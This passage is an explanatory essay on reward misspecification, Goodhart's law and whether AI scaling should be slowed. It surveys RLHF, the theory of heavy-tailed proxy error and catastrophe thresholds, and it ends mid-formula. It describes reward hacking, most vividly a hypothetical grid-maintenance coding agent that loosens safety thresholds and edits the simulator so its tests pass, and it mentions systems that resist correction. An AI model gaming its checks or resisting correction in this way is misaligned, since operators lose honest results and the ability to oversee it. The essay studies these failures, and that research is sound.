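# Should imperfect objectives slow the scaling of AI?

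## The question and the terms it needs

Developers train AI systems to pursue objectives that a computer can measure, but these objectives only approximate what the developers want. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of the AI company OpenAI, describes a well-known example from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most players take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced. They trained their agent by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to repeat the ones that earned reward. The agent ended up circling in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught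 fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet on average it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

The true goal is what the developer wants, whether or not anyone can write it down. In this case, it is to win the race. The proxy objective is the measurable target that training optimises instead, which here is points. Misspecification is any difference between the two. Clark and Amodei thought that such proxies often work well but sometimes lead to dangerous behaviour. The remedies they listed were all ways to set a better target, such as letting the agent imitate human players or having people rate its runs. They did not propose a weaker agent, although skill did contribute to the failure. An agent that could not time its circles well would have gained little from the lagoon and might have collected its points along the course instead.

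In a video game, a better reward fixes the problem. For AI systems that write software and act on their own for hours, people disagree about whether errors of this kind are a reason to build less capable systems, or to build them more slowly.

### How a frontier model gets its objectives

The boat had a single objective, which was visible on the screen. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, is trained on several objectives one after another, and each introduces a proxy.

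Training begins with pretraining. Developers feed the model a vast quantity of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. In symbols, they minimise

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

which is small when the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives high probability to the token $x_t$ that really came next. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters and went through 33 trillion tokens. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 gives more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The developers want knowledge and sound reasoning; the proxy is agreement with what people happened to write. Where people often repeat a mistake, a model lowers its loss by predicting the mistake.

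Next, developers try to make the model useful to the people who will ask it things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as rewarding outputs that match human preferences and penalising those that do not. Nobody can rate every output by hand, so developers train a second network, the reward model, on a sample of comparisons. Suppose that for a prompt $x$ a rater preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$. The reward model $r$ learns by minimising

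$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, so that the loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. The language model then trains towards high values of $r$, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the model that came out of the earlier stage.

This stacks two proxies. The rater's judgement stands in for what the developer wants, and the reward model's score stands in for the rater's judgement. A hurried rater may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, and the reward model may also predict that rater's preferences badly. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that a learned reward model has the same limitations as any other trained model, so some misspecification always remains. Some developers now use another language model as the judge. It marks an answer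 against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and a formula combines the marks into one reward. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks but make it depend strongly on the quality of the judge.

For mathematics and programming, developers can often use a program instead of a judge to check the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the rule as a positive reward for a correct answer and zero for any other. DeepSeek used this method for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the developers left out a neural reward model because they found that one may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy objective in ways the developer did not intend, as the boat did.

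DeepSeek's algorithm samples a group of answers to the same problem and credits answer $i$ with

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)},$$

so that answers which beat the group average become more likely. If every answer in the group fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. This fits what Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, concluded from controlled experiments: the method succeeds only where the base model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability. Presumably the same holds for undesired behaviour. Reward can strengthen a shortcut only after the model has stumbled on it.

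Automatic checks are harder to exploit than a reward model, but they are still proxies. A model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, and a program can pass every test its developers wrote but fail on an input they forgot. The training recipe in *DeepSeek-V4* also penalizes length to control how long the model reasons. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in this way and then trained the final model to imitate them, so the final model's last objective was to match models that had themselves been trained on proxies.

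### Pressure on a proxy

How much this matters depends on optimisation pressure, which is how hard a system is pushed towards high proxy scores by more training, more search or greater capability. Maier and colleagues make this precise by considering all the models that a training process might produce and keeping only the top share $\alpha$ by proxy score. A smaller $\alpha$ means stronger pressure. If $M$ is the proxy score and $G$ is the true goal, the discrepancy is $M-G$. A developer who keeps the candidates with the highest $M$ keeps some that are good (high $G$) and some whose proxy score overstates how good they are (high $M-G$), and can't tell them apart using $M$ alone.

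Goodhart's law is that a measure stops tracking what it measured once people use it as a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in Britain. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the law with an office-cleaning robot. Under ordinary conditions, the robot's success might be proportional to the bleach it uses. But if its designers reward it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

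The law alone is not enough to support the argument for restraint, because a measure can stop tracking the goal while performance on the goal merely levels off. The argument also requires a breaking point, a level of optimisation pressure beyond which more pressure reduces performance on the true goal. Whether one exists depends on mathematical conditions concerning the discrepancy between the measure and the goal.

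Training can also go wrong when the target is right but the model learns something else that earns the same score in training. This is called misgeneralisation. Maier and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that learned to recognise insects from natural photographs. Insects usually sit on leaves, so the classifier came to associate foliage with insects, and it can fail on an insect against an unusual background. One can tell the two faults apart by scoring the failure on the developers' own measure. The boat in the lagoon scores high, which shows that the measure was wrong and a better reward would have helped. The mislabelled insect scores low because the measure was correct labelling, so the classifier needed different photographs. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Maier and colleagues point out that a finite set of examples specifies the target only for the cases it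 covers, and on that view misgeneralisation is another source of misspecification.

They also break down how far a trained model $\hat f$ falls short of the best possible model $f^*$ on the stated objective, where $L$ is the loss:

$$L(\hat f)-L(f^*)=\text{optimisation error}+\text{estimation error}+\text{approximation error}.$$

Optimisation error arises because training stops before it reaches the best parameters, estimation error because the data are finite, and approximation error because the model is too small to represent the ideal solution. More compute, more data and bigger models tend to reduce these errors. Scaling means increasing compute, data, model size or reinforcement learning to obtain more capable systems. It therefore brings a model closer to its proxy objective, but does not by itself bring the proxy closer to the true goal. Developers may, however, use a more capable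 model to build a better proxy.

### Wiener's warning and its descendants

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had the main idea before any of these techniques existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) compared automatic machines to fairy-tale magic that grants wishes literally. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner by making bottles it cannot sell. A machine that learns strategy from a war game may sacrifice the country to win on points if the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants.

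In his best-known sentence, Wiener wrote that if people use a machine whose action is too fast and irrevocable for them to interrupt, they need to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He was therefore worried about a wrong purpose combined with the loss of any chance to correct it. He also thought that human understanding of machines should develop in step with their performance, and he called it naive to assume that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better.

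By 2016 the concern had become a research agenda. Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the process fails. The designer may write down the wrong objective, may know the right one but lack the resources to check often whether the system meets it, or may specify the objective correctly but get bad behaviour because the data is poor or the model is limited. They wrote that developers could often correct such faults without much harm in the relatively simple systems of the day. An advertising system with a broken feedback loop, for example, loses some revenue until somebody replaces it. They thought the problem might grow more severe with more complicated rewards and with agents that act over longer periods.

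### The argument for restraint

Maier and colleagues combine these pieces into an argument for limiting AI development. It has five steps when worded to cover slowing development as well as stopping it.

1. Objectives are imperfect. Whatever developers measure differs somehow from what they want. Hardly anyone disputes this, although developers who train on checkable answers can reply that in mathematics the difference is small.

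2. More optimisation can widen the gap. As pressure on the proxy rises, the true goal may stop improving and then decline. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* challenges this for language models, with the thesis that their later training is robust to erroneous rewards.

3. The harm could be irreversible. For almost any goal, a system does better if it keeps running, gains resources and avoids modification, a tendency that philosophers call instrumental convergence; a capable system with a wrong goal might therefore resist correction. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that power-seeking of this kind follows from the theorems people cite for it, and Southan, Ward and Semler raise a separate objection to instrumental convergence.

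4. Nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. To calculate it, one would need a formula for the true goal, and anyone who had that formula could train on it directly. Technical optimists, who expect ordinary engineering to keep AI systems close to their developers' intentions, answer that nobody needs the calculation if developers test each system and correct it as they go.

5. So developers should slow or cap scaling. Accelerationists, who hold that AI development should go as fast as possible, or faster than now, reject this because delay has costs too.

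The first four steps describe the world, and the last says what to do about it. Someone can accept the first four and still reject the last, because it also depends on epistemic restraint, the principle that people should slow or limit a line of work when they know too little about its effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes governments as facing an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may be ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for proof may leave societies exposed. The same report, whose evidence ends before December 2025, judged that the AI systems of that time lacked the capabilities for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The third step is therefore a claim about where further scaling leads.

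### A slower pace or a permanent ceiling

"Slow or cap" covers two policies that need different justifications. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without halting it, and some leading developers asked for it in 2026. A ceiling is a level that nobody may pass. Maier and colleagues want a ceiling, which they call a principled limit. Developers could impose it by stopping training early, with a safety margin, or by restricting the model's capacity so that it cannot optimise past a certain point.

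A slower pace only postpones the breaking point, so it helps only if people use the time to find better objectives or better ways to notice failure. Wiener's wish that understanding should keep up with performance is a reason for pacing in this sense. A permanent ceiling doesn't depend on such progress, but it permanently gives up any benefits of scaling further. The fourth step of the argument also makes a ceiling hard to set, because if nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody can be certain that a given ceiling is below it. A cap that developers may lift once they meet some condition, such as showing that they can reliably detect reward hacking, is an intermediate policy. It amounts to pacing if they eventually meet the condition and to a permanent ceiling otherwise.

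## When optimising an imperfect measure helps and when it harms

The argument for restraint depends on its second step, that optimising a proxy can eventually reduce performance on the true goal. The proxy's imperfection alone doesn't establish this. Exam marks measure ability imperfectly, yet a university that admits the applicants with the best marks will usually get better students than one that draws lots. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a positive correlation between a proxy and a goal does not show that maximising the proxy maximises the goal, but stronger optimisation doesn't necessarily lower performance either. The effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

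To study the question, researchers write the proxy score as

$$M = G + \xi,$$

where $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between the score and the true value $G$, or the error for short. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat optimisation as the selection of top scorers from a pool of candidates, which could be research papers, strategic plans or possible settings of a neural network's parameters. What matters is the average $G$ of the candidates that remain.

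### Error as noise

Suppose $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a candidate scores 4, its $G$ and $\xi$ add up to 4. Because they have the same distribution, each contributes half on average, so the expected true value is 2. At a score of 6 it is 3. Selecting for a higher score always raises the expected true value, but it requires many more candidates, since about one in 430 scores 4 or more and about one in 90,000 scores 6 or more.

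The next case has the same $G$ but a heavy-tailed $\xi$, meaning that extreme values of $\xi$ are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom is a standard example. Its probability density falls off as a power of the distance from zero, while the normal density falls off faster than any power.

| Proxy score $M$ | Expected $G$ with normal error | Expected $G$ with heavy-tailed error |
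|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.20 |

At a score of 1, the two columns are nearly the same. At 10, almost the whole score in the right-hand column is error. A candidate can reach 10 with an ordinary $G$ of 0 and an error of 10, or with a $G$ of 5 and an error of 5. The first combination is about 20,000 times as likely as the second when the error is heavy-tailed, but far less likely when the error is normal.

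The right-hand column peaks at a score somewhat above 3 and then falls, but there is a limit to how far it can fall. When $\xi$ is independent of $G$, a candidate with a higher $G$ needs a smaller $\xi$ to clear any given threshold, so it is always at least as likely to pass as one with a lower $G$. Independent noise can therefore cancel the whole benefit of selecting everything above a threshold, but it can't make the average $G$ lower than choosing at random would.

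### Error from gaming

A system that learns can also discover how to produce the error. Suppose it divides 10 units of effort between real work and gaming the measure. Each unit of real work adds 1 to both the proxy and the true value, while each unit of gaming adds 2 to the proxy and takes 1 from the true value. With $g$ units of gaming,

$$M = (10-g) + 2g = 10 + g, \qquad G = (10-g) - g = 10 - 2g.$$

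With no gaming, the proxy and the true value $G$ are both 10. As optimisation moves effort $g$ into gaming, the proxy rises to 20 and the true value falls to −10, passing zero when the proxy is at 15. The harm occurs because the error, $3g$, depends on $G$ and is largest where $G$ is lowest. A heavy tail can't be the cause, since the error never exceeds 30. Economists have worked on this problem since Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that agents shift their effort towards measured tasks, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their result to AI alignment.

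In this example the true value falls from the start. Often it rises first, because a system with spare effort can improve both the measure and the true value by working harder. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example in which the true value rises and then falls. A model has three possible answers to a prompt. Two are ordinary answers that each come up 49 percent of the time, and their true acceptability is 0.9 and 0.6. The third is a hack that comes up 2 percent of the time and has an acceptability of 0.4. The reward combines acceptability with a spurious feature that is strongest in the hack, so the ordinary answers get rewards of 0.62 and 0.48 and the hack gets 0.64. Over the model's normal output, reward and acceptability correlate positively because the hack is rare.

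Suppose a developer now draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, which is called best-of-n selection. A single answer has an average acceptability of 0.74. With four draws the average rises to 0.84, since the better ordinary answer usually gets the highest reward. It falls to 0.73 with twenty draws and 0.47 with a hundred, because by then most batches contain the hack, which always gets the highest reward. The breaking point is four draws for a reward that never exceeds 0.64 and looks informative on ordinary output.

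A small error in a proxy reward can stop an agent from pursuing its intended goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that receives a large reward for reaching a final goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it also gives a twentieth of the large reward for standing on an intermediate step. The agent then gets more reward per unit of time by staying on that step forever, so it never pursues the goal.

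### Benign, weak and strong regimes

El-Mhamdi and Hoang turned these intuitions into theorems. They tracked the correlation between $M$ and $G$ within the top share $\alpha$ of candidates as $\alpha$ shrinks, mostly assuming that the goal and the error are independent. With normal distributions, the correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly. With a true goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exponentially distributed error, the average $G$ rises with $M$ up to a threshold and then stays constant. This is because an exponential variable is memoryless. However large it already is, the expected excess is the same, so among the top scorers a higher score gives no further information about $G$.

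With the same bounded goal and a power-law error, $G$ rises, then falls sharply back towards the average of an unselected candidate. If the density of the error shrinks as $x^{-\beta}$, then once the threshold $m$ is high enough, the candidates that pass it with a true value of $g$ have an expected score of

$$m + \frac{m-g}{\beta-2}.$$

The expected overshoot decreases as $g$ increases, because candidates with a lower $g$ need a bigger error to get through, and under a power law a bigger required error means a bigger expected overshoot. The very top of the ranking therefore favours worse candidates over better ones.

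El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a worrying rule of thumb from this. When the error has a thick tail, selecting a share of candidates smaller than about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ may backfire, where $\rho$ is the correlation between measure and goal in the whole pool. A correlation of 0.9 would justify keeping no fewer than the top 49 percent, and keeping only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. But the rule depends heavily on the goal being bounded. If the goal $G$ also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is thicker. If the goal's tail is thicker, the measure $M$ becomes an excellent guide at the extremes. If the error's tail is thicker, selection may still backfire only when it is very strict. In one numerical illustration, this began only at about the top one in four million.

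They also dropped the assumption that the error is independent of $G$, and constructed a case where selection makes the expected $G$ fall without limit, although the error averages zero at every value of $G$. This can happen when the error's tail is thickest for the worst candidates. A simulation of a content recommender showed a milder version of this effect. The measure underestimated how strongly past recommendations would shape a user's tastes, but its correlation with the goal was 0.8. The best algorithm in the pool had a true score of 56,539, while the one with the highest measured score had a true score of 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard so simple a model as compelling evidence about practice.

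Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sorted the outcomes by what happens as $M$ grows without limit.

| Regime | Behaviour of the true goal |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | $M$ stays informative among top scorers, and $G$ approaches its maximum |
| Benign | $M$ stops correlating with $G$ among top scorers, but $G$ still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | $G$ stays below a level short of its maximum |
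| Strong | $G$ falls to its minimum |

By these definitions, the normal example above is benign, the heavy-tailed example is weak and the gaming example is strong. The earlier paper by El-Mhamdi and Hoang used "strong" for any negative correlation among top scorers, so it counted power-law error as strong even though $G$ only returns to its average. A "strong Goodhart's law" can therefore mean either that optimisation loses its gains or that it produces the worst possible result, so it helps to check which definition is in use.

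Majka and El-Mhamdi's main contribution concerns dependence. If $G$ and $\xi$ are jointly normal with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, the expected $G$ above a high threshold $m$ is approximately

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

Setting $a=b=1$ and $c=0$ gives the slope of one half from the first example. Because the slope does not depend on $m$, a proxy in this normal model never reaches a breaking point if it correlates positively with the goal at the outset, which requires $a+c>0$. A moderately negative covariance can even raise the slope, since a high score then requires a higher $G$ to make up for the error.

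In their other case, the goal $G$ is exponentially distributed, and the error follows a power law and tends to be large where $G$ is small. The expected $G$ then falls towards zero, its minimum, and falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, whereas a heavier tail made things worse when the error was independent of the goal. Anyone who measures only the thickness of the tail could therefore misjudge which of two proxies is safer. This weakens any general case for restraint that rests on tails, including that of Maier and colleagues, who use the results for independent error and acknowledge that the proofs cover specific families of distributions.

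### Why a penalty for drift may fail

The usual precaution against a reward model's mistakes is the penalty for straying from the base model, the one that reinforcement learning started with. Formally, training looks for the policy $\pi$, the model's way of choosing answers, that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[M]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

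Here $\pi_0$ is the base model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's output probabilities are from the base model's. The penalty keeps the model near its base in the hope that the reward model will score its outputs accurately.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a penalty on KL divergence from the base model can fail when the reward's error is heavy-tailed. Suppose that the base model's answers get a reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and that a new model gives such answers with probability $1/t$ but otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by more than 1, because a share $1/t$ of its answers each get more than $t$. The KL divergence is roughly $(2\ln t-1)/t$, which is 0.08 at $t=100$ and 0.002 at $t=10{,}000$. The new model can therefore keep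 the same gain while shrinking the penalty towards zero, by giving rarer and more extreme answers. If the base probability were $e^{-t}$, a light tail, the same change would produce a KL divergence close to 1 however large $t$ became.

Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" to mean that the reward can grow without limit while the true value ends up no better than the base model's. According to a comment under the related post *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the word came from "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses one skill while it learns another. The commenter adds that an infinitely bad result does not occur under the post's assumptions, which include independence.

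The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and drift would both keep growing, which might let the true value grow as well. They worry more about training that holds drift at a fixed level, because a model may then do best by hacking more severely and letting its ordinary answers get worse. By contrast, when the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, the true value grows without limit as developers relax the penalty.

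The method of optimisation matters too. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n selection avoids the severe failure for a class of rewards that includes some heavy-tailed ones, though not power laws. The developer can only pick from answers that the base model produced, so the reward grows no faster than a power of $\log n$. This limits how extreme the scores can get, but the chosen answer may still be bad, as the example with three answers showed.

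Kwa and colleagues then measured two open reward models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and a medium one called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked roughly normally distributed, while Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. To examine more of the tail, they ran an algorithm that searches for sequences with unusually high reward. The best sequence it found was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would require about 13 units of KL divergence and raise average reward by only a few hundredths. The search found no sequence that would give an extreme reward for little KL divergence. However, it covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and a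 light-tailed reward is evidence of a light-tailed error but not proof.

If these rewards are light-tailed, the theory for independent error predicts that more optimisation should keep helping. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true performance eventually fell when they optimised against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues attribute the mismatch to dependence between error and true value, writing that independence seems to fail in practice. They also give an example where assumptions weaker than independence don't ensure that optimisation keeps helping. In it, the error is normally distributed and averages zero, but affects only mediocre answers. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers with lucky errors, so the true value stalls even though nothing has a heavy tail.

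### Objectives that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) explain where harmful dependence might come from. In their model, people value $L$ attributes of the world, but the proxy depends on only $J<L$ of them. True utility $U$ and a cost $C$ both increase with every attribute. Only states with $C\le 0$ are feasible, so the attributes can't all increase without limit. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

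From this they prove that if optimisation settles in a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the system could score higher by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a measured one. Their example is a recommender system that affects advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The best arrangement gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, complete optimisation gives about 7.07 to each of those and nothing to the other two, so utility falls to about 14.1.

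That theorem does not show whether the final state is worse than the present one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's stronger result is that optimisation eventually pushes true utility below any given level if two conditions hold. First, the set of states that meet the resource limit and have at least a given utility must be compact, which here means roughly that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or undesirable. Second, the lowest value that at least one omitted attribute can take must be low enough.

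The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong. He imagines a world with happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither of which can fall below zero, under the limit $2^x+2^y\le 20$. True utility is $x+y$, but the proxy is $x$ alone. Fully optimising the proxy yields about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That is worse for someone who starts with 3 of each (a total of 6) but slightly better for someone who starts with 2 of each (a total of 4). Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why only the first person is worse off. Compactness is also too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound, and surely a proxy can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

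Neth replaces it with a condition he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted attribute is currently above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present. Fully optimising the proxy must then leave people worse off than they are now. Starting from 3 of each satisfies the condition, but starting from 2 of each does not.

This preserves the core of the original result, since the proof that omitted attributes go to their floors never used compactness. The general guarantee of unlimited harm is lost, because it relied on utility and at least one attribute being able to fall without limit. Under the repaired claim, which is more modest and more credible, fully optimising a fixed and incomplete proxy makes things worse wherever the present is tolerable partly because of something the proxy ignores. Neth stresses that the result concerns only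 the long run and gives no rate, so we can't use it to tell whether a given amount of optimisation is already too much. The proof also needs every omitted attribute to compete with the measured ones for the same resources. A chatbot could become more accurate without becoming less polite, in which case nothing drives politeness to its floor.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that true utility rises in the model if the system leaves the omitted attributes untouched. It also rises if people keep updating the proxy to cover what currently matters most, provided that the system wastes no resources and doesn't change the world too fast for them to react. The condition on speed resembles the argument for pacing AI, in mathematical form. Neth replies that to choose the right updates, people would have to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, and they use proxies because they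 lack those measurements.

### What developers can check

The tail of the reward itself is the easiest to measure, because developers can sample and score as many answers as they like. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) models it separately for each prompt, since one prompt may have many answers near the maximum reward and another hardly any. For mathematics and programming, where a checker returns 1 or 0, the reward has no heavy tail. This rules out the exploit that Kwa and colleagues described, in which a model gets very high reward while barely departing from the base model, but a model can still game a bounded reward.

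The tail of the error is harder to measure, because calculating it requires knowing $G$. *Whether or Where?* (2026) audits the extremes of reward scores against labelled outcomes and looks for the number of draws at which selection starts to do harm. Such an audit is feasible where somebody knows the right answers, as with exam questions. Good labels are scarce for long research projects or career advice, which is why developers use a proxy there. The labels must also cover outputs with extreme scores. In the first table above, a developer who saw only scores near 1 would have to distinguish an average of 0.5 from one of 0.46.

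Independence is the assumption least likely to hold. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raises the score, including errors the model has found a way to produce. A deployed system also changes the people and data around it, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that this feedback could itself create heavy tails. Developers can test for dependence by having careful judges compare high-scoring answers with ordinary ones, though this works only as far as the judges can recognise a good answer.

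For Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result to apply, the omitted attributes would have to compete with the measured ones, and training would have to push close to the proxy's maximum. Some attributes clearly do compete; for example, a longer answer takes more of the reader's time. Developers can watch for this during training by tracking attributes they leave out of the reward, such as length or factual accuracy, but only those that someone has thought of and found a way to measure.

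## Whether greater capability turns small errors into catastrophe

Fully optimising an incomplete proxy can leave people worse off than they are now, but that need not be a catastrophe. The boat in CoastRunners, for example, only lost a race. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, point out that most reward hacks in the research literature are harmless and developers can usually repair the objective afterwards. Anyone who expects disaster from more capable systems has to explain why their reward hacks would be more harmful or harder to repair.

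A small error in an objective can produce the worst available result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves this for an agent that stays on an intermediate step forever. The true reward for staying there is −1 per move, which is the worst possible average in that environment but not much of a disaster. How much harm an error does depends on what the agent can affect, and a system that runs a power grid can cause far worse outcomes than one that steers a boat in a video game.

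### Judging outcomes and judging actions

Marklund and colleagues call an objective consequentialist if it scores only the outcomes of an agent's actions, and deontological if it scores the actions themselves. Pretraining is deontological because it compares each predicted token with the one a person wrote, regardless of what the text leads to. Rewarding a program for passing a set of tests is consequentialist because every program that passes earns the same reward.

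Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, explain the difference with a cake. Someone who follows exact instructions has a task defined mostly by actions, while someone told only to produce a cake has a task defined by its outcome. For a purely outcome-based goal,

$$P(\text{success}\mid\text{final state, actions})=P(\text{success}\mid\text{final state}),$$

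so once we know how things ended, knowing how the agent got there adds nothing.

Such objectives are useful because they specify a result without specifying the method. Nobody can write down the steps that cure cancer, but people can describe success, for instance as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed. Barnett and Gillen argue that large research projects keep running into unforeseen obstacles, so an AI must work out new strategies as it goes, and these strategies have only their result in common. Training an agent to imitate human researchers doesn't reward it for steps that none of them would have taken.

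Rewarding an outcome is dangerous because the reward covers every way of reaching it, including ways the designer would have forbidden after a moment's thought. Designers can add rules about actions, such as a ban on killing or a procedure the agent must follow, and many real objectives cover both outcomes and actions. A rater who scores a chatbot's reply before anyone acts on it is judging an action, whereas a score based on whether the customer's problem went away measures an outcome. The theorems of Marklund and colleagues apply only to objectives that score outcomes.

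### Two baselines and a definition of catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An uninformed policy is a way of behaving that contains no information about the world or what the designer wants. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie on the floor. Marklund and colleagues call the best average result from such behaviour the contemporary value, because it represents the designer's position before any AI has had an effect.

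An uninformed reward is an objective unrelated to what the designer wants, such as the output of an untrained network. A superintelligent robot that understood the world perfectly but pursued this reward would rearrange its surroundings into whatever the network scored highly, which might look nothing like the world we know. The primordial value is the best average result in this case, and Marklund and colleagues expect it to be close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1, far below the contemporary value.

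A small example, simpler than the paper's model, shows how random behaviour can do much better than skilled pursuit of a random goal. Suppose an agent can reach 1,000 outcomes, of which only 10 are safe. Existing arrangements protect people, so 60 percent of policies lead to one of the safe outcomes, and the other 40 percent are spread over the 990 unsafe ones. The agent draws some policies at random, works out where each leads, and carries out the one whose outcome ranks highest under its objective. If the objective is arbitrary, each outcome is equally likely to rank highest. If it is slightly informed, each safe outcome is twice as likely to rank highest as each unsafe one.

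| Policies considered | Chance of a safe result, arbitrary objective | Chance of a safe result, slightly informed objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 54% | 69% |
| 100 | 20% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 2% |

An agent that considers only one policy behaves at random. One that considers 10,000 finds nearly all the unsafe outcomes, although each is very hard to reach by accident, so the arrangements that made random behaviour safe no longer protect anyone. Within each column of the table, the objective stays the same and only the thoroughness of the search changes.

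Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if the expected true value falls below a safety threshold, which they place somewhere between the two baselines. If the threshold were just under the contemporary value, even a mild loss would count as catastrophic, so how alarming the theorems are depends on the threshold chosen.

The paper's practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the utility company keeps the service it has now. Random edits would also do little harm, because an agent needs considerable skill even to write a change that the company accepts. In the harmful case, a skilled agent maximises a proxy based on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent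 loosens those thresholds to reduce outages, then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. The proxy improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

The company could forbid both tricks once it knew about them. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually patch any failure that somebody has identified, but they think there are too many possible failures to identify and exclude in advance. In their first theorem, they try to measure how much a designer would have to specify.

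### How much information a safe objective needs

The theorem concerns $I(G;M)$, the mutual information between the true goal $G$ and the proxy $M$. This is the number of bits the proxy contains about what the designer wants. A designer who sends messages of a fixed length must send at least that many bits. If the agent's expected true value is to reach the safety threshold $s$, then under the theorem's assumptions

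$$I(G;M)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\left(s\log_2\frac{s}{b}+(1-s)\log_2\frac{1-s}{1-b}\right).$$

Here the baseline $b$ is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results it is based on. The attainability of an outcome is the probability that a capable agent aiming for it can bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The value $p$ is the highest attainability of any outcome.

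With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the expression in brackets is

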